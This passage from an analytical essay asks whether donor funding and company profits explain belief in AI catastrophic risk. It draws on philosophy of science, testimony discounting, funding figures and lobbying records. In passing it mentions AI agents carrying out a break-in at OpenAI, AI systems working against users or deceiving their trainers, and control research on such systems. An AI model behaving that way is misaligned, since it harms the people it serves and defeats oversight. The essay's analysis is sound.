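In *The Rational and the Social* (1989), the philosopher James Robert Brown thought he had a general argument against using interests to explain why scientists choose a theory. Suppose several theories fit the data, and a historian says that scientists chose one because it served a certain interest. Brown argued that infinitely many other theories would fit the data and serve that interest equally well, so the interest cannot explain why they chose this one. If the historian adds a second interest, infinitely many theories will serve both. The historian must either stop at some point, leaving the choice unexplained, or keep adding interests forever. Brown called this the ultimate refutation of such explanations, and Bloor used the phrase as a heading when he answered his critics in the second edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery*.

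Bloor, using Edinburgh phrenology as his example, agreed that other theories might have served the middle class as well or better, but phrenology was the one that happened to be available. Interests explain choices among the theories that people actually have. In the same way, a diner's wish to save money explains why he ordered the soup and not the steak, even though one can imagine cheap dishes that were not on the menu. Ylikoski concludes that Brown chose the wrong contrast. Brown's argument would also prove too much, because if infinitely many theories fit the data, the data could not explain anyone's choice either.

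Even with Bloor's reply, a group's interest cannot explain why it took up one available theory rather than another that would have served it equally well, or why those theories were available. In Edinburgh, part of the explanation for both may be that Spurzheim came to lecture and Combe happened to meet him.

A common argument for the strong programme is that because data never determine a theory, something social must. Brown and Laudan both tried to refute this argument, and *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"* finds that neither succeeded. The argument still fails, because it needs a strong version of underdetermination that nobody has shown to be true.

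Lõhkivi (2002), in *The 'Science Wars' and the Duhem-Quine Argument of Underdetermination*, warns that the underdetermination argument can be used against the sociologists who rely on it. The argument treats rational and social causes of belief as opposed, which leaves sociologists to explain only what reason does not. Bloor's rule of symmetry was supposed to end that division of labour.

### Whether an interest discredits a belief

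The genetic fallacy is to infer that a belief is false from the way someone came to hold it. A traveller who reads the wrong day's timetable may still be right that her train leaves at nine. Barnes avoided this fallacy, as his remarks on Pearson's statistics show.

Ylikoski distinguishes two mistakes about interests and truth. The first is to justify a belief by the good it does the believer, which nobody would defend when stated plainly. The second, more tempting mistake is to infer that evidence had no influence on a scientist's choices because her professional interests explain them. Whether evidence influenced her choices depends on how those interests are arranged. Scientists build on one another's results and lose time and money if the results are wrong, so a scientist who wants a good reputation usually has to be accurate. The same ambition does much less to keep her accurate when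 nobody can check her forecasts for twenty years.

Some fields may be more open to outside influence than others. *The Role of Interests in Science* (1984), a lecture on how far practical concerns determine what scientists do, argues that the social sciences are by nature more open to it than the physical sciences. The lecture also treats the role of interests as relevant to whether science deserves its privileged position. That question is about how far to trust science as a whole, and one can ask it without inferring anything about a particular theory.

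People have good reason to give less weight to testimony from someone with an interest in the claim. Most people cannot check most of what experts tell them, and even experts depend on colleagues outside their own specialty, so they have to judge the source. Ylikoski notes that this involves asking whether the expert is competent and whether she is honest, and that judging her honesty includes asking what her motives are and how she benefits from the claim. This does not commit the genetic fallacy, because the listener is only deciding how much the expert's word adds to the other evidence.

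### How large the discount should be

An invented example shows how the discount works. Suppose experts say "high risk" with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. An expert is then four times as likely to say "high risk" if the claim is true as if it is false. A listener should multiply her earlier odds on the claim by this likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4. If she started at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, she should now be at even odds, or 50 per cent.

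Now suppose half of these experts would say "high risk" whatever they found, because their jobs depend on it, while the other half judge as before. The probability of hearing "high risk" becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the risk is high, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is low. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the listener who started at 20 per cent should move only to about 27 per cent.

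The testimony is much weaker, but it still favours the claim. Even if every expert would say "high risk" regardless of the actual risk, the ratio would fall to 1, and their testimony would not be evidence either way. It would count against the claim only if experts were more likely to say "high risk" when the risk was low. How much weaker the testimony is also depends on the share of experts who would say "high risk" regardless, and pointing out their interest doesn't reveal that share. If it were a tenth instead of a half, the ratio would be about 2.9.

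If an expert from the same group says "low risk", her statement needs no discount. She must belong to the half who judge for themselves, so her statement is still four times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. By the same calculation, if half of a group would say "low risk" regardless, that group's reassurances should be discounted but its warnings should keep their full weight.

Filtering needs a different correction. Suppose there are 100 honest experts, of whom about 80 will say "high risk" if the risk is high and about 20 will say it if the risk is low. A funder then hires ten who have already said "high risk". Because the funder could find ten such experts in either case, their agreement is no evidence of how high the risk is, even though each of them is sincere and might be a good judge. A listener can get around this by asking all 100, but that would not help in the same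 way if the funder's money had changed their answers.

A listener doesn't need to discount an argument for the expert's interests if she can check it herself. William Hamilton wanted to destroy phrenology, but anyone who doubted what he said about frontal sinuses could open a skull and look. The discount applies to what she has to take on trust, which may include the expert's assurance that there is nothing important on the other side. An expert with an interest in the conclusion can give sound arguments for it and leave out the ones against it, so it is worth reading the expert's opponents too.

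### Four tests

For most interest explanations, including those about AI risk, four tests are practical:

- Look for evidence of the interest apart from the belief itself, such as a contract, a budget or an old letter. Without it, the explanation is open to Woolgar's charge of circularity.
- Check the timing. If a researcher published her view five years before she took the job, the job did not give her the view, though it may make the view harder to give up.
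- Find people whose belief runs against their interest. A few exceptions are compatible with a general tendency, but if those who stand to lose by a belief hold it as often as those who stand to gain, the interest explains little.
- Separate selection from influence. This usually means following the same people before and after they receive the money or join the group, and comparing them with people who applied and were turned down.

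## Philanthropic funding as an explanation of concern about AI risk

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research and policy work on AI catastrophe. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics argue that researchers believe in the danger, or say they do, because these donors want them to.

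The funding explanation doesn't require anyone to lie. If donors who fear a catastrophe decide who can make a living by studying AI risk, their selection alone could fill the field with people who share their fear. A senator who asks for an expert would then probably meet one of them.

### The critics and the replies

Brendan Bordelon of Politico brought the argument to a wide audience in October 2023. His article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He warned that this network could crowd out other worries about AI and benefit companies with ties to it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute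 for Public Service, which placed such fellows, had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. A week after Bordelon's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new policy groups with similar donors. Some of the groups wanted limits on the most advanced models.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, has tracked this funding the longest. In *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, on the site Techdirt, she wrote that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014. By late 2025 she put the figure at over $1 billion, most of it from Moskovitz, and called the result a top-down movement with no grassroots. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, drew on her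 research and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI.

Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. This is poor evidence for his explanation, because the same survey found similar levels in Canada (40 per cent) and the Netherlands (36 per cent), where these donors have been much less active. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, more people would presumably fear extinction.

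More criticism appeared in 2026. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged that the movement's charities, political committees and advocacy groups had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. Even if they did, people who sincerely agree about a danger also plan campaigns together, so the planning doesn't explain their belief. A report by the Bull Moose Project, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes at second hand, put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion. Most of that can't have been for AI risk, because Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, much of it to global health.

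Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports technological progress as well as work on AI's risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has defended paying for outside scrutiny of AI companies on the grounds that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Adelstein replied that some wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. This answers the claim that the donors' money shows the belief to be false, but it doesn't explain why the belief is so common.

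### How much money there is

In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI grantmaking puts its funding for technical safety research, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects it to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for donors and grant seekers, lets readers compare donors, though it counts a somewhat wider range of grants.

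| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| All thirteen funders listed | about $566m | about $1,850m |

The figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. They exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research. By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the total in 2025 and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. The field's dependence on Moskovitz's fortune is falling a little more slowly, because he also pays for $29 million of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

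The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution has no other funder yet. Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Some recipients have more funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several principal supporters of that research group.

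### Jobs, topics and beliefs

Philanthropic funding could explain how large and visible the field is, which topics its members work on, or what they privately believe. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but critics often move from one to another.

There is good evidence that funding affects the size of the field. Donors can enlarge a field by choosing whom to fund, and very few people make those choices. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, tells applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Funding also makes a field more visible. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents in July 2026, it turned to Redwood, which could do the work because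 donors had paid for a staff of specialists.

Researchers' choice of topics is harder to trace to money, but donors can influence it, since a researcher who needs a salary considers what funders want. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and has blind spots. It had been slow to expand its funding of technical research, and it says conservative policy groups may be a bad fit for Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. If the main funder neglects a subject, fewer researchers will work on it, even if they think it is important.

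A critic who claims that money changes private beliefs needs to show how. Grants might put people among colleagues and evidence that persuade them, or grantees might come to believe what suits their interests. If she claims only that grantees keep their doubts to themselves, she needs to find people who lost funding for voicing them, or who say something different in private.

Funders do sometimes react to what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. Its organisers also say they don't want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. A researcher who wants the fund's money has reason to be careful, but this rule probably restrains the most alarmed people more than the sceptics. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that the large effective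 altruist donors avoid them to keep their influence with AI companies. Some grantees have also moved on to very different work. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy had supported for years, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Concern before the money

People worried about AI long before anyone could earn a living by working on the problem. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than any human would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it would tell them how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it later became a centre of research on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before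 Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the area in 2015.

So Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cannot explain with its money where the idea of AI risk came from. Its money may still explain why many people hold the idea now. These are separate questions, just as Pearson's reasons for inventing a coefficient don't explain why a psychologist uses it today. To answer the second, one has to compare when particular people became concerned with when they were funded. Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of catastrophic risk in 2023, when he was already one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and had ample research money from other sources. Two years later he founded LawZero, a safety organisation, with support from donors that included Open Philanthropy. His case fits donors choosing someone who was already concerned much better than it fits their money making him concerned.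 It is much harder to tell which happened with a graduate student who first meets the subject on a course that Coefficient Giving pays for and then lives on its scholarship.

The donors also changed their minds about AI risk. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors and published a long critique of it. He doubted its central argument, partly because he thought people could build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. He wrote in an essay that year that he had once assumed the relevant experts had good reasons not to worry, but had come to think no established field had really studied the question.

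Berger has a similar history. He joined to work on global public health and was initially sceptical of the focus on AI, but now thinks the early grants look good in hindsight. His case is weaker evidence than Karnofsky's because he changed his mind while working for an organisation that had already committed to that focus. Karnofsky decided where the money went, so the wish to please a funder can't explain his change of mind. But he spent those years talking to people who were worried about AI, and they may have influenced him in other ways.

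More recent changes at Coefficient Giving follow publicly observable events. The head of its AI grantmaking now expects very powerful AI sooner, and attributes this to rapid technical progress, AI companies' growing revenue, AI agents that write software, and daily use of the models. A donor whose grants increase as the technology improves looks more like they are responding to evidence than buying a conclusion, though they may still give that evidence too much weight.

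### When FTX collapsed

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. By the summer it had committed more than $130 million, part of it to AI safety. In November his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money the fund had promised them.

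This was an unplanned test of whether grants were sustaining people's fear of AI. If they were, we would expect some of the stranded grantees to lose interest or grow more sceptical, but there is no sign that many did. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, based on more than 25 conversations with senior people in early 2024, reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety.

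But the experiment had flaws. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so the newcomers of 2023 may have been responding to that. Open Philanthropy was still making grants, so researchers who lost one source of money could hope for another. And a year without a grant may be too short to change the minds of people who have built their careers on the subject.

Nuclear security offers a comparison in which funding fell without a new technology arriving in the same month. The MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest philanthropic funder, withdrew in 2020, and annual funding fell from $50 million to $30 million. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* says that people with decades of experience would no longer find jobs. A specialist who loses her job leaves the field and becomes harder for journalists to find, but losing the job gives her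 no reason to think nuclear war is less likely.

A fall in the value of AI companies might provide the next test. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash could reduce their grants. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because a crash could also mean that AI progress had slowed, which would give researchers a good reason to worry less whether or not they had lost their grants.

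### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that greatly changed its views on AI. It had estimated that if developers built human-level systems by 2070, there was a 15 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential through losing control of AI. An argument could win by moving this estimate in either direction. FTX collapsed before the fund awarded anything.

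Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes, and mostly rewarded people who argued that the risk was lower, or that advanced AI was further off, than many in the field expected. One of the two first prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, people would save less and long-term real interest rates would be high, but rates were low. The other went to Quintin Pope, who criticised a common comparison with human evolution. Humans suddenly became far more capable than other animals, and some researchers expect AI systems to make a similar jump and escape their training. Pope answered that humans advanced so fast because they began to pass on knowledge through culture, and that AI training has no equivalent change ahead of it. Other winners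 argued that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default, and that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

A funder that wanted only agreement probably wouldn't have paid for these essays. But the prizes came to less than 0.05% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a single prize doesn't support a career of arguing that the risk is small. The winning essays also didn't persuade Coefficient Giving to spend less.

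### What drug trials can teach

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 studies comparing drug and medical device trials paid for by the manufacturer with trials paid for by others. Favourable results were 1.27 times as common in the manufacturers' trials, so if 50 of every 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' trials would. Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common.

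A more demanding test is whether commercially funded trials report larger effects. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues compared the odds ratio for each treatment in commercially funded trials with the odds ratio in other trials. In their newer review, the ratio between the two averaged 0.95, where a figure below 1 means that treatments looked better in commercially funded trials. That difference could be due to chance, but in trials where the funder was likely to have influenced the work, effects looked about 12 per cent larger.

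Sponsors can get favourable results without falsifying any, for example by testing a drug against a weak rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The economist Tamar Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors, and Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* describes her evidence that unpublished results partly explain why sponsors' trials look favourable. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, objects that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money as such distorts results. His objection matters more for explaining a sponsored trial's result than for deciding how far to trust it.

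Such studies are possible in medicine because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in one area are often similar enough to compare. AI risk research is much less uniform. Some organisations disclose a good deal. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticises the lack of any regulator requiring groups that evaluate AI companies to declare conflicts of interest, as drug researchers must.

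It is also less clear what the donor would count as a good result. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a donor who fears AI may welcome both a paper that finds a new danger and one that finds a way to make AI safe. Anyone who repeated Lundh's study for AI would have to define a favorable conclusion in advance, and the people judging each paper's conclusions shouldn't know who paid for it. They would also need papers on the same question by researchers with other funding. These are scarce when one donor supplies most of the philanthropic money, and many of the remaining researchers work for AI companies, which have interests of their own.

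Following grant applicants would be an easier way to distinguish influence from selection. In a 2026 funding round that Manifund describes, the organisers of grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Before applicants in such a round hear the decision, a researcher could ask them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then ask them again two years later. If the people who got grants had become more worried than those who narrowly missed them, that would be evidence that funding influences beliefs. If the two groups still agreed, but both were far more worried than computer scientists who had never applied, selection would be the better explanation.

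## Company profit as an explanation of both alarm and reassurance

AI companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced AI, and their profits depend partly on what the public and governments believe about its dangers. Critics use this interest to explain both alarm and reassurance. Some say companies spread fear of catastrophe, either to bring about regulation that hurts their rivals or because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Others say companies and their employees play down the danger because their income depends on the technology.

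### Fear as a business strategy

The best-known version of the first charge comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who divided those calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. During American Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers made fortunes from the ban by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He added that people paid salaries or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably Bootleggers too. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links behind this accusation and found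 a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns.

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations succeed. A moral campaign gives politicians a respectable reason to pass a law, and a business that profits from the law helps them pass it. Yandle took the Baptists' disapproval of drink as given. In the same way, Andreessen's argument could explain why an AI bill passes without explaining why anyone fears AI.

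Andreessen accepted that he had to consider his opponents' arguments and not just impugn their motives. He then called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, and returned to his opponents' motives because he found their position so unscientific. The biochemists in Gilbert and Mulkay's study did much the same when they decided that a colleague's view was wrong and then explained it by his character.

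Two researchers made similar charges in October 2023. OODA Loop quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, as saying that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

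In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering as a strategy. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. 404 Media reported that Sacks was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

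By 2026 the capture argument was popular on both the right and the left. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson recalled how airlines had captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone can therefore believe that companies exploit fear and still want strict rules.

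One version of the charge is that companies use alarm as advertising, which could benefit them even without any law. The State of AI argues that for five years talk of extinction did Anthropic very little harm and helped its business by setting it apart from competitors as the careful company.

### Reassurance and salaries

When the novelist Upton Sinclair ran for governor of California in 1934, he used to tell his audiences that it is hard to make a man understand something if he is paid not to understand it. Critics of AI companies often quote this line, and it seems to fit the heads of the largest technology companies. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. These statements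 are hard to reconcile with the view that big technology companies in general promote fear.

Altman has expressed both alarm and reassurance. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct. A cynic could say that alarm first helped him attract money and researchers, and that reassurance later helped him sell a product. He may instead have become more hopeful as he saw how OpenAI's systems behaved. To explain the change by profit, a critic has to show that alarm had stopped being profitable by 2023, and that this was why Altman changed what he said.

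### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different conduct, though not always different enough to tell them apart.

| | Fear to restrict rivals | Fear to advertise | Reassurance to protect income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Leading companies support rules that cost their rivals more | Companies talk about danger but avoid costly rules | Companies oppose rules that cost them money |
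| Warnings | Mainly to legislators | Mainly to customers, investors and recruits | Rare while profits are at stake |
| Staff who leave | Warn less | Warn less | Warn more |

Whether a rule hurts rivals depends on its details. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. If complying with a law cost every company a hypothetical $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, but a company with revenue of $600 million would pay about 1.7 per cent, roughly a hundred times Anthropic's share.

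When Sacks repeated his charge that August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue, low spending on training or less capable models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it is less convincing about well-funded challengers such as Mistral, which could pass the threshold just as they become serious competitors.

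### What the companies did about the laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company, xAI.

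Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic's position changed. In July 2024 it declined to support the bill unless legislators narrowed it, for example by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Asking for a weaker bill would be odd if Anthropic wanted a barrier against rivals. If it cared only about avoiding costs, it could have joined OpenAI in opposing the bill.

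SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalise what leading companies already did. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another safety law for the most advanced models, in June 2025. Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, and one of its sponsors replied that he had written it so that it would not apply to them. One would not expect this complaint from a company trying to shut out small rivals, though large companies also speak up for small ones when they dislike a law themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to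 SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke favourably of it.

In 2022 OpenAI lobbied EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2023 Altman asked American senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. About a week later he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, a threat he soon withdrew. Mistral, then a small French start-up, also lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the act.

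| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

On this record, most companies' lobbying looks more like an attempt to avoid costs than an attempt to raise barriers against rivals. But lobbying is poor evidence of belief, because an executive can think AI might cause extinction and still consider a particular bill badly written.

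### Rival election spending

Two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, have fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it had raised over $100 million by June. Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, wants more regulation. Its side had spent more on elections by June, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

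The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, but another super PAC had spent $10 million supporting Lasher, so we cannot tell from the result what the AI money achieved.

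Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By late October it had spent only $7.4 million and still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) connects the change of tactics with a backlash in both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost in November.

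Donors who spend such sums must think that regulation matters a lot to them, but a company's leading position in AI can't explain which side they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to advanced closed models. Techdirt quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter restrictions would secure OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead. If those executives were right, Brockman had a financial reason to want restrictions, yet he paid to oppose them.

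### Anthropic and the government in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected something like this from companies building a technology "powerful enough to scare people". Frightening the government is evidently a risky way to restrict competitors, since Anthropic's warnings could backfire, but the order does not show why the company gave those warnings.

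In the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic acknowledged that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted by Lansing). Investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus, so this statement is more than advertising. It still isn't strong evidence of self-sacrifice, because companies tend to list every risk they can think of, and investors are more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an exaggerated one.

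The same month, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026) explains their objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but would let the evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also override the main state laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models.

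Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety. Sacks had used the same interests to explain why Anthropic wanted overly strict regulation. By the Leibniz principle, the same interests cannot explain both, so one of these critics must name something else that accounts for the difference.

Hashim suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect itself because the government had recently targeted it. The timing fits, since the June order came before the draft. But Anthropic had already asked California in 2024 to give up its power to act before any harm occurred, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

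In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI policy, quotes a different explanation from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress will not pass a law unless it limits regulation somewhere. He promised to revise the part on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a model might do irreversible harm while the government argued its case in court. An honest compromise and a self-serving draft could contain the same clauses, so it would be more informative to know whether Anthropic asked for these protections before any legislator demanded them.

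In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The signatories included both companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe and companies whose leaders dismiss the possibility. All of them had reason to please a president who could restrict their products, so their signatures are very weak evidence of what they believe.

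### Whether finer contrasts help

Profit could still explain opposite conduct if what was profitable varied by company, law or audience. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models for anyone to download, so a law that made developers responsible for what other people do with their models would have been especially costly for it. This helps explain why Meta resisted regulation more than Anthropic did. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic came to accept it, since none of the three released its leading models openly.

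Comparing laws works better. Companies fought SB 1047 much harder than SB 53, which mostly required them to keep doing what they were already doing. Audience matters too. Altman was asking the senators for an agency that did not yet exist and might never cost OpenAI anything, while the European law was nearly ready. In most of these cases, companies accept rules that are cheap or remote and resist those that are expensive and specific. We can apply this explanation without guessing whether executives privately fear extinction.

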